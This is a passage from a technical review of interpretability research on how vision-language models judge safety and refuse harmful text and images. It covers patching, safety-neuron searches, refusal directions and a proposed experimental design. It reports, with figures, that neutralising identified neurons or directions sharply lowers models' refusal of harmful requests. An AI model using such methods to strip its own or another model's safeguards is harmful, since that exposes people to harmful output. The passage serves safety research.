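Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, used patching on a safety task. Their dataset, SSU-Bench, contains pairs of inputs in which one small change makes a safe combination of picture and text unsafe, even though the picture and the text are each harmless alone.

In 57 text pairs, the picture stays the same and one word or number in the question changes. With a picture of a railing at the edge of a drop, "Can I stand behind the railing?" becomes "Can I stand beyond the railing?" In 60 image pairs, the question stays the same and part of the picture changes, such as the colour of a traffic light when the user asks whether they can cross. Two people reviewed every candidate and kept only those they agreed on.

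The researchers instructed the models to say "Yes" if the combination was safe and "No" if it was unsafe, instead of answering the user's question. They then copied activations between the safe and unsafe versions, one layer at a time, and scored the effect from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a full move to the other version's verdict). For text pairs, they patched the changed word, the tokens after it, or the last position. For image pairs, they patched the visual tokens for the edited region, the most important word in the question, or the last position.

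In all three models, patching the changed word or image region was effective in the earlier layers but not in the later ones. Patching the last position had little effect in the early layers, then rapidly became effective. The next table gives the first layer, counting from 0, at which inserting the safe run's activation at the last position moved an unsafe run more than halfway to the safe verdict on average.

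| Model | Decoder layers | Text pairs used | Image pairs used | First effective layer, text pairs | First effective layer, image pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 36 | 25 | 45 | 44 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 32 | 15 | 19 | 18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 26 | 25 | 26 | 26 |

The layers for text and image pairs are very close, but the halfway mark doesn't capture some differences. In Qwen2.5-VL, the average score for image pairs jumped from 0.09 to 0.51 at layer 44, while the score for text pairs was already 0.43 at that layer and reached 0.69 at layer 45. Patching in the other direction, from unsafe to safe, gave layers 45, 19 and 25 for text pairs and 45, 20 and 25 for image pairs. So neither text nor images consistently comes first, and a difference of one layer means little. The two sets also used different instructions and sources of pictures, so text and images can't be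 compared cleanly.

Even an exact match would show only that the two kinds of evidence reach the last position at about the same depth, and different heads could carry them there. The same pattern would probably appear for a question with no safety content, because the model always has to gather information at the last position before it answers. Salazar and colleagues saw this shift to the last position for shapes and their locations.

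The researchers next computed a direction from the average difference between safe and unsafe activations at the last position, leaving out the pair they were testing so the direction couldn't contain anything specific to it. Adding this direction changed the verdict in roughly the same layers as patching did. This suggests that different pairs share a component for "safe" or "unsafe" at the last position.

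That comes close to testing whether text and images share a direction, but the researchers estimated a separate direction for each model and each set of pairs. They never applied a direction from the text pairs to the image pairs, or the reverse. Such a test would need little new work, since the activations and both directions already exist.

Even if the direction transfers, it may partly represent the word "No" instead of a judgement about safety, because every unsafe input should get the answer "No". A direction computed from other yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the car red?", would be a good control. If it changed the safety verdicts as much as the safety direction did, the transfer would show only that the model has one way of answering yes or no.

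SSU-Bench also shows how closely the internal signal follows the model's own verdict. It uses the direction to score the last position's activation for every input, including those the model misjudged. At the layers in the table, the scores predicted the model's verdict with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.995 for image pairs and 0.98 to 1.00 for text pairs. In the first third of the layers, the AUROC was only 0.43 to 0.68. The scores were much worse at predicting the correct label, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82 for image pairs in the last layer.

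So when a model wrongly judged a dangerous scene to be safe, this signal usually indicated "safe" too. There was no sign at that position of a correct judgement that the model failed to report, although one could exist elsewhere. This matters for distinguishing a failure to detect harm from a failure to refuse it, but the experiment covers only the verdict the model gives when asked for one.

The interventions also apply only to inputs that the models judged correctly. Qwen2.5-VL got both versions right in 43 of 57 text pairs but only 25 of 60 image pairs, and InternVL3 did so in 39 text pairs and 15 image pairs. These counts precede the check for which text pairs differed by a single token. The models missed the effect of a changed picture much more often than that of a changed word, though the pairs may also differ in difficulty. The image results come from the minority of cases in which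 the model noticed the danger, so they can't show where it went wrong in the rest.

The patching also has limited precision in locating the evidence. In 46 of the 60 image pairs, the editing tool changed pixels outside the intended region, and the vision encoder spreads information between image patches regardless of the edit. Patching the most important word of the question had little effect on image pairs, but the researchers didn't patch the whole question at once, so the visual evidence may have passed through several other words.

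### What a graph of features adds

Patching shows where information has an effect, and a circuit lists the components involved, but neither shows what the components compute. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* addresses this by tracing how one interpretable feature leads to another inside Gemma 3 4B.

The method uses transcoders, which work like sparse autoencoders except that they receive what goes into an MLP and learn to predict what comes out:

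f = ReLU(Wx + b), keeping only the 48 largest values

MLP(x) ≈ Df + c

Replacing every MLP with its transcoder gives a model that computes with the features in f, which people can try to label. The researchers build an attribution graph for one prompt by fixing the attention weights at their values on that prompt. The remaining model is then linear, so the influence of one feature on another is

A = (activation of the first feature) × (its weight on the second)

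The influences on a feature add up to its total input, so the graph accounts for how each feature became active. An extra node holds whatever the transcoder failed to predict. People then group features with similar roles and simplify the graph by hand.

In one example, the model received a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". The researchers suppressed the middle-layer features for the appearance of Mars and activated those they had found for Earth. Features in later layers and the answer then switched to Earth. In another example, the picture of Mars activated features for rockets and space shuttles, although it contained neither. A harmful photograph might similarly activate features for crime-related things it doesn't show, and a graph could reveal whether these features lead to a refusal.

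Graphs can also show that a model reaches an answer in an unexpected way. Given an image of a hand with six fingers, the model answered five. The graph had a path from the image through features for hands to features for the number five, and the researchers found no feature for six objects. For an ordinary hand, this path would give the right answer without any counting. Similarly, if a model refused the lock-cutting photograph only because of the bolt cutters, a graph could show this, but a refusal rate could not.

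Most features that responded to both the appearance and the meaning of an object appeared only from about layer 20 of 34. Earlier layers mostly had separate features for pictures and for words, though some features for numerals seemed to join the two sooner. This fits the near-zero overlap at the data positions but is harder to reconcile with Nikankin and colleagues' finding that the activations for images in Gemma 3 12B resembled those for the matching text through most of the model. The two models differ in size, and the studies also used different measures. Cosine similarity can be high because many activations have something in common, even if the features for particular objects remain separate.

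The evidence from these graphs is still thin. The study covers one model and a handful of prompts, none about safety. The researchers built the circuits by hand and judged most of the interventions by inspection, without measuring how often they worked. Computing the features for a single graph takes about 20 hours on a high-end GPU, so comparing hundreds of harmful requests would take a lot of compute.

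Because the method fixes the attention weights, the graph also shows what information the heads carried but not why they attended to some positions and not others, which is central to refusal. If a model answers a harmful question because its late heads never attend to the bolt cutters, the graph will show no influence from that part of the picture, but it won't show the cause, which lies in how the model computed the attention weights.

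## Safety neurons for text and for images

The circuit comparisons cover counting, recalling facts and judging safety on request, but not refusal. Li and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether the same components produce refusals of harmful text and harmful images. They searched ten vision-language models for neurons that produce refusal, once using harmful text and once using harmful images, then neutralised each set to see what the models stopped refusing.

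### How the search works

The researchers use "neuron" broadly, for any single number inside an MLP or in the output of an attention layer, read at the last input position. A model has about a million of these, so they first narrow the search with a screen that takes little compute. They keep the harmful inputs that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered, and train simple classifiers on the activations to tell the two groups apart. The roughly 2,000 neurons per model that differ most between the groups become candidates.

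A neuron's activation can differ between the groups without affecting refusal. So the researchers take the 500 highest-ranked candidates and, one at a time, replace each neuron's activation on harmful inputs with its average over harmless inputs. This simulates what the neuron would do if the request had looked safe. They then measure how much the probability of starting the answer with a refusal falls.

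Changing almost any neuron moves this probability a little, so they do the same to 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool and give each candidate a score:

Z = (candidate's average fall − controls' average fall) / standard deviation of the controls' falls

Suppose neutralising a candidate lowers the probability of refusal by 0.020, while the controls lower it by 0.001 on average with a standard deviation of 0.004. Then Z is 4.75, which is very unlikely to occur by chance. But with 500 candidates, about 25 would pass an ordinary 5% threshold even if none mattered. The researchers therefore apply a false-discovery correction, which tightens the threshold so that only about 5% of the confirmed neurons should be false positives.

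The text search used 900 harmful and 900 harmless requests. The image search used 2,417 harmful and 2,417 harmless pictures, each paired with the neutral question asking for the steps of the activity shown, so only the picture showed whether the request was harmful.

### Neurons that compensate

A single search can miss neurons because of self-repair, in which other components make up for the loss when an experimenter ablates one. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found imperfect and noisy self-repair in the later layers of several text models.

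*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of backup heads compensating for ablated ones in the small text model GPT-2. When the model completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing "Mary". Ablating all three reduces the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the main and backup heads together has an effect 1.9 times as large as the sum of their separate effects.

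A fully dormant backup looks like an irrelevant head in the intact model, so Gong and colleagues measured how much each head's effect grew after removing the three main heads. This measure identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. The AUROC was about 0.40 when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, so these backups compensate for particular heads rather than for damage in general.

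Li and colleagues deal with this by searching three times, each time holding the neurons confirmed in earlier rounds at their harmless averages. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they found 76, 22 and 7 text neurons in the three rounds.

Some of the neurons found in later rounds may not be backups. Each round tests a fixed number of candidates and excludes those already confirmed, so later rounds reach neurons lower in the ranking. Some neurons from the second round might have passed in the first if the researchers had tested more candidates.

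There is also a dispute about what self-repair is. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components don't switch on at all. They studied true-or-false judgements in four text models, in each of which one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. They varied the signal in those neurons by degrees and found that the contribution of a later component mostly followed a straight line:

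contribution = own + γλ

λ is 1 when the main neurons carry their normal signal, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A component with own = 0.5 and γ = −2 lowers the right answer's score by 1.5 in the intact model and raises it by 0.5 when the signal is gone. This component was already offsetting the main neurons' signal in the intact model, though the change makes it look like a backup.

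If refusal works this way, some neurons from the later rounds could oppose refusal in the intact model. The total count would then overstate how many neurons normally help a model refuse, although all of them would still matter for how refusal responds to damage.

### What the searches found

The researchers confirmed an average of 88 safety neurons per model for text and 4 for images. The next table shows the change in refusal rate, in percentage points, after they neutralised each set. The direct requests are harmful questions, with results averaged over eight picture conditions, including one with no picture. The scenes are harmful pictures shown with the neutral question.

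| Model | Text neurons | Image neurons | Direct requests, text set neutralised | Scenes, refusal before | Scenes, text set neutralised | Scenes, image set neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 1 | −72.0 | 62.1% | −24.5 | +6.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 | 4 | −87.0 | 56.3% | −26.3 | +24.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 | 3 | −11.1 | 89.2% | −14.5 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 | 1 | −27.0 | 88.7% | −25.6 | +5.6 |
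| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 9 | −8.0 | 93.4% | −32.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 | 8 | −40.0 | 50.8% | −9.2 | +5.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 | 5 | −43.1 | 57.8% | −13.6 | −2.1 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 | 9 | −48.9 | 55.4% | −24.3 | −6.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 123 | 0 | −26.7 | 89.1% | −26.4 | none to test |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 | 0 | −65.0 | 10.4% | +0.2 | none to test |

Neutralising the text set lowered refusal by an average of 43 points for direct requests and 20 for scenes. It hardly affected general ability, as scores on a broad knowledge test changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested.

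Neutralising the image neurons lowered refusal by 2.8 to 40 points on held-out pictures from the collection used in the search, but had no consistent effect on a separate evaluation set. For example, neutralising a single neuron in Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered refusal by 40 points on the held-out pictures and had no effect on the evaluation set. The researchers suggest that these neurons respond to surface features of the harmful search pictures, 82.5% of which came from one dataset.

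They conclude that refusal works mainly through text neurons, while safety for images is "diffuse", meaning not concentrated in a few neurons.

### How much do the text neurons do for pictures?

The 20-point fall is evidence of partial sharing, because the question was harmless and the researchers had found the neurons using text alone.

Pictures may depend on these neurons as much as text does, despite the smaller fall for scenes. The fall was larger for scenes than for direct requests in Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and about the same in Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 4. One explanation for the larger fall is that pictures trigger refusal more weakly. Suppose a model refuses when an internal score exceeds 2, and that direct requests score 6 and scenes score 3. Neutralising neurons that contribute 1.5 to both lowers direct requests to 4.5, which the model still refuses, and scenes to 1.5, which it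 no longer refuses.

With the text set neutralised, the models still refused about 46% of scenes and about 49% of direct requests. The search evidently missed much of what produces refusal even for text, so the remaining refusals don't point to a separate image mechanism either.

The researchers report no results for harmless scenes, so some of the 20 points could reflect a general tendency not to list steps from pictures. They also don't compare the result with neutralising an equal number of random neurons, which might have a similar effect if refusal of pictures is easy to disturb.

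Some of the text neurons may also affect only the wording of refusals. This is most likely in the two Qwen3.5 models, where stock phrases disappeared from answers to text requests much more often than refusals did. In Gemma 4, the fall in refusals was 97% as large as the fall in stock phrases on one set of text requests, but only 9% as large on another. However, Qwen3.5-9B had the largest fall in refusals of any model on scenes, as scored by a judge that read the meaning of each answer. The same neurons may mostly affect wording when refusal is certain, and affect whether the model refuses when the decision is close.

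### Why the image search found so few

Neutralising the text neurons shows that dozens of neurons together affect refusal of pictures, but the image search confirmed at most nine in any model. The search's limited sensitivity must partly explain the low count.

The controls may be one reason, since using the same threshold for text and images doesn't make the two searches equally sensitive. If refusal of images is easier to disturb, the control neurons' effects will vary more. In the earlier example, raising their standard deviation from 0.004 to 0.012 lowers the candidate's Z from 4.75 to 1.58, so the neuron no longer passes even though its effect is unchanged.

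Repeating the search also helps little with images. Each round neutralises the neurons found in earlier rounds so that backups can be detected, but when the first round finds one neuron or none, the second runs on a nearly unchanged model. The image search never neutralised the text neurons, so it would miss an image mechanism that acted as a backup to them.

Of the two zero counts, only Gemma 4's is evidence that no single neuron controls much of the model's refusal of pictures. Gemma 4 refused more than 90% of the harmful search pictures, whereas GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused only 5.7%, which left almost no refusal to trace to any neuron. Gemma 4's count doesn't show that the neurons involved are specific to images, since neutralising the text set lowered its refusal of scenes by 26 points.

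### Counting directions instead of neurons

Li and colleagues make a second argument for a difference between text and images, based on directions. At one layer, they found the directions that best separate harmful from harmless activations and removed the top k of them:

h′ = h − Σ (h · vᵢ) vᵢ

Here h is the activation and each vᵢ is a direction of length one. If refusal depends on a few directions, removing those should cause nearly all the loss of refusal, and removing more should have little further effect. The researchers conclude that about 5 directions capture safety for text and that at least 50 are needed for images.

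The full results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the only model with a random control, don't support this well. The table shows how many percentage points refusal fell after removing the chosen directions and after removing the same number of random ones. The "net" columns show the difference.

| Directions removed | Text | Random | Text, net | Images | Random | Images, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 5 | 25 |
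| 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 33 | 11 | 22 |
| 10 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 40 | 13 | 27 |
| 20 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 37 | 15 | 22 |
| 50 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 53 | 25 | 28 |
| 100 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 43 | 16 | 27 |

For images, the net effect is 25 points with one direction and 28 with fifty, and it goes up and down in between. The researchers point to the increase from 22 to 28 between 5 and 50 directions, but that increase depends on starting from one of the two lowest values in the column. One direction has nearly the same effect as fifty, the pattern they associate with text.

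The text effect levels off at five directions, but it is only about 5 points. In the same model, neutralising 105 neurons lowered refusal of direct requests by 72 points. The two experiments used different requests and ways of counting refusals, but the gap is so large that these directions probably miss most of what makes the model refuse text. We therefore can't infer from this result how many directions text refusal needs.

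GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking is the exception. Removing five text directions lowered its refusal by 48 points and removing fifty lowered it by 52, as expected if the mechanism is concentrated in a few directions. But its refusal of pictures was too rare to measure, so this result can't be compared with one for images.

In the other three models, the image effect grew as the number of directions rose from 5 to 50, from 7 to 42 points in Qwen3-VL-2B, 4 to 19 in Qwen3-VL-8B and 13 to 22 in Qwen3-VL-32B. These figures have no random-direction control. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the control grew by 14 points over the same range, and a similar increase would account for most or all of the growth in the 8B and 32B models. The 35-point growth in the 2B model is harder to explain this way, though random directions may do more damage in a smaller model.

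The random control also gives some support to the idea that refusal of images is fragile. Removing fifty random directions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered refusal by 25 points for images and 3 for text. If the model only narrowly refused many of the images, we would expect almost any disturbance to make it refuse fewer of them.

We couldn't infer the number of mechanisms even from a reliable count of directions. The 11 refusal directions that Joad and colleagues compared seem to share a core of refusal features and to differ in category-specific features that shape the style of the refusal. Similarly, fifty image directions could include one refusal signal and many directions that represent what the pictures show. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the dimensions of safety from those of vision in general.

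### A study that found high overlap

Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*. They compared the safety neurons in Qwen3-VL-8B for requests whose harm is mainly in the image with those for requests whose harm is mainly in the text. The two sets overlapped by about 70 to 80% within each of ten languages.

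They scored each neuron by multiplying its average activation on harmful inputs by the size of the vector it adds to the residual stream. They then took the highest-scoring neurons and removed those that also ranked high on harmless inputs. This method selects neurons for being active, so the selected neurons may not affect refusal. While recording activations, they also told the model that the input contained confirmed harmful content and that it must refuse. Neurons that respond to this instruction would appear in both sets of neurons, and comparing against harmless inputs would remove them only if those inputs came with the same instruction. Both kinds of request combined a picture with text, so neither set came from text alone.

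The safety neurons matter for safety. Neutralising them raised the share of unsafe answers from 30.7% to 51.2% when the harm was mainly in the picture, and from 19.6% to 58.4% when it was mainly in the text. Neutralising random neurons instead gave 26.1% and 20.7%. The effect of neutralising the safety neurons was about twice as large for text as for pictures, as in the study by Li and colleagues.

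Shi and colleagues also tested whether neurons found with one kind of harm work for the other. Neurons found with text harm cut unsafe answers to picture harm by 45%, and neurons found with picture harm cut unsafe answers to text harm by 60%. The team takes this as evidence of partial sharing. But in their main training experiment, training an equal number of random neurons cut unsafe answers by 75% for picture harm and 62% for text harm. Safety training evidently works through many different neurons, so the success of a transferred set is weak evidence that the model normally uses it for both.

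The two studies disagree mostly because they count different things. The 70 to 80% overlap is an upper estimate of sharing, since it includes neurons that respond to the instruction to refuse. The count of 0 to 9 is a lower estimate of how many neurons matter for images, since it leaves out neurons with small individual effects.

### Attention heads, MLPs and subspaces

Of the 40 image neurons that Li and colleagues confirmed, 35 are in MLPs and 5 are in attention outputs. The search may underestimate the role of attention, because it changed one number at a time, while an attention head adds a whole vector to the residual stream.

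Studies that ablate whole heads find larger effects. In *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on each head's output to find heads that could separate harmful from harmless prompts after very few training examples. Neutralising 32 of these heads lowered refusal by 15% and hardly changed general ability. *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (2025) reports that ablating five heads raised the rate of harmful answers to previously refused inputs by 59% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 67% in MiniGPT-v2-7B.

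Zheng and colleagues also found fewer such heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and fewer refusals, when a picture accompanied the harmful text than when the text came alone. Safety training on the vision-language model increased the number of heads and raised the refusal rate from 41.9% to 81.3%. They interpret the drop in heads as vision removing some of the model's "shields". But the heads could still be working and receiving a weaker signal, and the count doesn't show whether the same heads respond to text and to pictures.

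Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, compared attention and MLPs in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B. They blocked a few layers at a time, and harmful answers rose most when those layers were in the middle of the model. Within the middle layers, disabling the MLPs raised harmful answers much more than making every attention head spread its attention evenly. This agrees with the neuron search, but disabling an MLP is the more severe intervention because it removes the MLP's entire contribution, while a head with even attention still moves information between positions.

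They then built separate sets of directions for text and for images, using the activations of the tokens most related to successful attacks. For each direction u they computed

λ = (spread of harmful activations along u) / (spread of harmless activations along u)

and kept the 256 directions with the highest λ. Removing these directions made the models safer, because here they represent harmful content that the model acts on and not its tendency to refuse. The next table gives the share of harmful answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three tests. The last uses pictures with added noise, tuned to provoke harmful answers.

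| Directions removed | JailBreakV | MM-SafetyBench | Pictures with tuned noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 36.3% | 61.1% |
| Text set only | 10.7% | 26.7% | 46.1% |
| Image set only | 14.3% | 17.5% | 15.5% |
| Both sets | 6.6% | 8.7% | 4.6% |
| Random | 22.3% | 36.1% | 64.4% |

Each set helped on all three tests. The text set helped more on JailBreakV, where many attacks are in the text, and the image set helped more on the other two. This fits a partly shared structure better than a wholly shared or wholly separate one.

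The researchers chose to use 256 directions, so that number is not evidence of how many dimensions safety occupies. The image set may also represent something other than harm. Fu and colleagues built it by comparing ordinary photographs with attack pictures, many of which contained tuned noise or written instructions. Its large effect on noisy pictures could come from detecting the noise, and none of the tests shows its effect on a clear photograph of a crime.

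## How to test for shared and modality-specific mechanisms

The existing studies lack a test on clear photographs of crimes, and they have other gaps. Li and colleagues don't report how often their models refuse to list steps from a harmless photograph, Nikankin and colleagues didn't study refusal, and Xiao and colleagues took an average signal from text and added it to picture requests without checking which components responded to it. An eight-step experiment could fill these gaps and help choose between the four possible answers: a wholly shared mechanism, wholly separate ones, separate early parts with shared late parts, and a shared mechanism that pictures trigger weakly.

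Most of the steps have precedents. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, evidence for a circuit is strong when patching the circuit restores the behaviour, ablating it destroys the behaviour, a simpler replacement preserves the behaviour, and the effect carries over to new examples. Three parts of the design are proposals that go beyond established practice: matching every harmful input across text and pictures, scoring overlap against a ceiling, and copying activations from a typed request into the run on the matching photograph.

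### 1. Present the same harm in several forms

The experimenter collects several hundred harmful activities, such as cutting the lock off someone else's bicycle, then finds a photograph and writes a short description of each. The experimenter always asks the model for the steps of the activity in the same neutral words, and changes only the accompanying photograph or description.

| Form | Material that comes with the question | Purpose |
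|---|---|---|
| Typed | The description | Gives the refusal rate for text |
| Typed, with a blank picture | The description and a white picture | Shows the effect of attaching any picture |
| Drawn | The description as a picture of words | Shows the effect of reading the harm from a picture |
| Photograph | The photograph | Tests harm that the model has to see |
| Photograph with caption | The photograph and the description | Shows whether a photograph weakens refusal of harm that is also in words |

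Every harmful item also needs a harmless counterpart in the same forms, such as the owner opening the same lock with a key, photographed from the same angle.

Unless the text and images have matched content, a difference in how a model processes them may come from the subject rather than the modality. Li and colleagues took their harmful requests from three text collections and most of their harmful pictures from a separate image collection. Their text requests also stated the harm in the question, while their pictures came with a neutral question. The two sets of neurons could therefore differ because the inputs involved different crimes or wording.

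The test needs a harmless match for each harmful input, because otherwise a model that refuses to list steps from any photograph, harmful or not, would seem to be detecting harm. The test also needs a blank picture to separate the effect of a harmful photograph from the effect of attaching any picture. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attaching a picture changed one model's refusal rate by 51 points.

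The choice of twin also determines what patching can find, because patching traces whatever differs between the two inputs (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Swapping activations between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that handle the landmark, while swapping with an Italian version of the same sentence finds the parts that handle the language. If the harmful photograph shows a dark street and its twin a sunny one, patching will also find components that respond to darkness.

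Matching a photograph with a description is hard because photographs are ambiguous and a description can state what a photograph only suggests. Li and colleagues had two language models score 21,211 candidate pictures for harm and for whether they showed an activity with steps, and kept only 2,417. For this design, two people should independently review each item, as Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues did for their pairs, and the experimenter should keep it only if both agree that the photograph and description convey the same harm.

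### 2. Check that the model can name the hazard

In a separate run, the experimenter asks the model what the person is doing and whether it could hurt anyone. A model that mistakes bolt cutters for a bicycle pump will answer the neutral question helpfully. Without this check, the experimenter would count the recognition error as a failure of the refusal mechanism.

When a model fails the check on a photograph, the experimenter should drop both the photograph and the typed version of the same item. Otherwise the text data will include hard cases that are missing from the image data. The experimenter should also report how many items failed, because the remaining photographs will be easier than average.

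A model may name a hazard only when asked about it, so the experimenter should also compute Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness score when the model is given the neutral question, and compare the scores for each harmful photograph and its matched harmless one.

### 3. Label by behaviour and require enough refusals

The experimenter compares harmful inputs that the model refused with harmless inputs that it answered, as Li and colleagues did, so that the search doesn't return components that only detect weapons or blood.

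Each form needs enough refusals for a meaningful comparison. Li and colleagues stopped a search round if it had fewer than 20 usable refusals, but comparing text with photographs requires more. With 100 inputs per form and refusal rates near 50%, the standard error of each rate is about 5 points, so a 10-point gap could easily arise by chance. With 400 inputs per form, the standard error is 2.5 points. A model that hardly ever refuses photographs, such as GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, is unsuitable for finding image components.

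The choice of refusal measure can distort a comparison between text and images. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a token's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. So if a model refuses 95% of typed requests and 60% of photographs, the same internal change will look much larger for photographs when measured in probability. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference, which for refusal would be the score for starting a refusal minus the score for starting an answer.

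The logit difference can also be misleading, because damaging the model can shrink it, which looks like a loss of refusal. The experimenter should therefore also judge complete answers and check that the model still handles the harmless twins properly.

### 4. Find the components separately, by the same rules

The experimenter runs three searches, one with typed inputs, one with drawn inputs and one with photographs, using the same number of examples, the same kinds of component and the same threshold in each. All three should include control neurons and repeated rounds, as Li and colleagues' search did.

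Each search should patch in both directions, because either direction alone misses some components. Copying activations from the harmless twin into the harmful run shows which components the model needs to refuse, and copying in the other direction shows which components are enough to cause a refusal.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two simple circuits. Suppose a model refuses only if one attention head detects a cutting tool and another detects that the bicycle belongs to someone else. Replacing either head's output in the harmful run stops the refusal, so the search finds both heads. Copying one head's output into the harmless run does nothing, because the other signal is still missing. Now suppose either head alone is enough to cause a refusal. Replacing one head's output in the harmful run then has no effect, but copying either head's output into the harmless run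 produces a refusal.

Li and colleagues patched only in the first direction. If several components can each trigger refusal of a photograph, their search would probably have missed most of them despite its repeated rounds. This could be another reason they found so few image neurons.

The replacement value also affects the result. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes three common choices: zero, the component's average over a dataset, and its activation on another input. It cites the argument that zeros and averages can push the model into states it would never reach naturally. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable-looking changes in how researchers measure faithfulness often change the scores significantly. A difference between text and images should therefore hold for at least two kinds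 of replacement.

The same faithfulness threshold can give circuits of different sizes. With the 80% threshold that Nikankin and colleagues used, the text circuits contained 7% of the model's components on average and the image circuits 15%. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, avoids depending on one threshold by measuring faithfulness at many circuit sizes and taking the area under the curve. It also measures the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness, where 0 is best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports a competition that used both scores. Circuits for text and photographs can similarly be compared at several matched sizes, such as 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of components.

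Finally, the experimenter should test the search on a case where the right answer is known. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a short list of image components means that the model has few of them or that the search missed some. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They trained small models on a task with two rules, confirmed by ablation that six of the models used a different group of components for each rule, and checked that their method detected the difference. For refusal, an experimenter could train a copy of the vision-language model to decline any picture that contains a green triangle, whatever the question. A good search should find components that matter for this behaviour but not for refusing typed requests.

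### 5. Measure overlap against a ceiling

The overlap formula is the intersection over union that Nikankin and colleagues used. As a constructed example, take a model with 1,000 components, a text circuit of 100 and an image circuit of 150, with 40 components in both. Two random circuits of these sizes would have 100 × 150 / 1,000 = 15 components in common, so

overlap = 40 / (100 + 150 − 40) = 0.19

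overlap by chance = 15 / (100 + 150 − 15) = 0.064

normalised overlap = (0.19 − 0.064) / (1 − 0.064) = 0.135

A score of 0.135 suggests two nearly separate mechanisms. But the normalisation assumes that two searches for the same mechanism would agree perfectly, and they don't. To find out how well they agree, the experimenter splits the text data into two halves, searches each half and measures the overlap between the two text circuits. If it is 0.50, that figure is the ceiling, and it replaces the 1 in the formula:

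overlap relative to the ceiling = (0.19 − 0.064) / (0.50 − 0.064) = 0.29

The above-chance overlap between the text and image circuits is now 29% of that between two text circuits. This is still low, but about twice the first score.

Comparing an overlap with its ceiling can change the conclusion. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which a text model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C, and has to produce D. They searched for circuits separately with common and rare words in five models from the Pythia family. In the largest model, circuits found with different kinds of words overlapped by 0.366, while circuits from two searches with the same kind of words overlapped by 0.385. The circuits contain about 3% of the model's connections, so chance overlap is tiny, and the overlap between the two kinds of words is about 95% of the ceiling. The low overlap of 0.366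 is therefore little evidence that the model copies common and rare words differently.

Other studies find that repeated searches disagree. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled their data 100 times, searched again each time, and got unstable circuits under nearly every change they tried. They attribute part of this instability to the model itself, because a component's exact effect varies a lot from one input to the next. They recommend routinely resampling and reporting stability. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits in GPT-2 varied across defensible choices of method, but were still more stable than random circuits of the same size, with instability scores of 0.27 and 0.42 respectively.

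*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits in image models became steadily more stable as the number of examples rose from 8 to 128, so two searches on half the data will agree less than two searches on all of it. To avoid setting the ceiling too low, the comparison between text and photographs should also use half the data on each side. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different prompt templates activate different circuits, so each half needs the same mix of wordings.

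Photographs need their own ceiling because the circuits found with them may be noisier. In the constructed example, if circuits from two halves of the photograph data overlapped by only 0.30, the average ceiling would be 0.40 and the relative overlap would rise to 0.38. Differences in circuit size also limit the score, since circuits of 100 and 150 components can't overlap by more than 0.67.

All this repetition takes a lot of compute. Bayat Makou and colleagues used about 736 GPU-hours to find circuits in text models of at most 1.4 billion parameters. For larger vision-language models, experimenters will probably have to use attribution patching, which needs less compute but adds its own noise.

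### 6. Neutralise each set and measure both kinds of refusal

Circuits with little overlap may still do the same job, so the next step is to disable the components found with text and measure refusal of both typed requests and photographs, then repeat the test with the components found with photographs.

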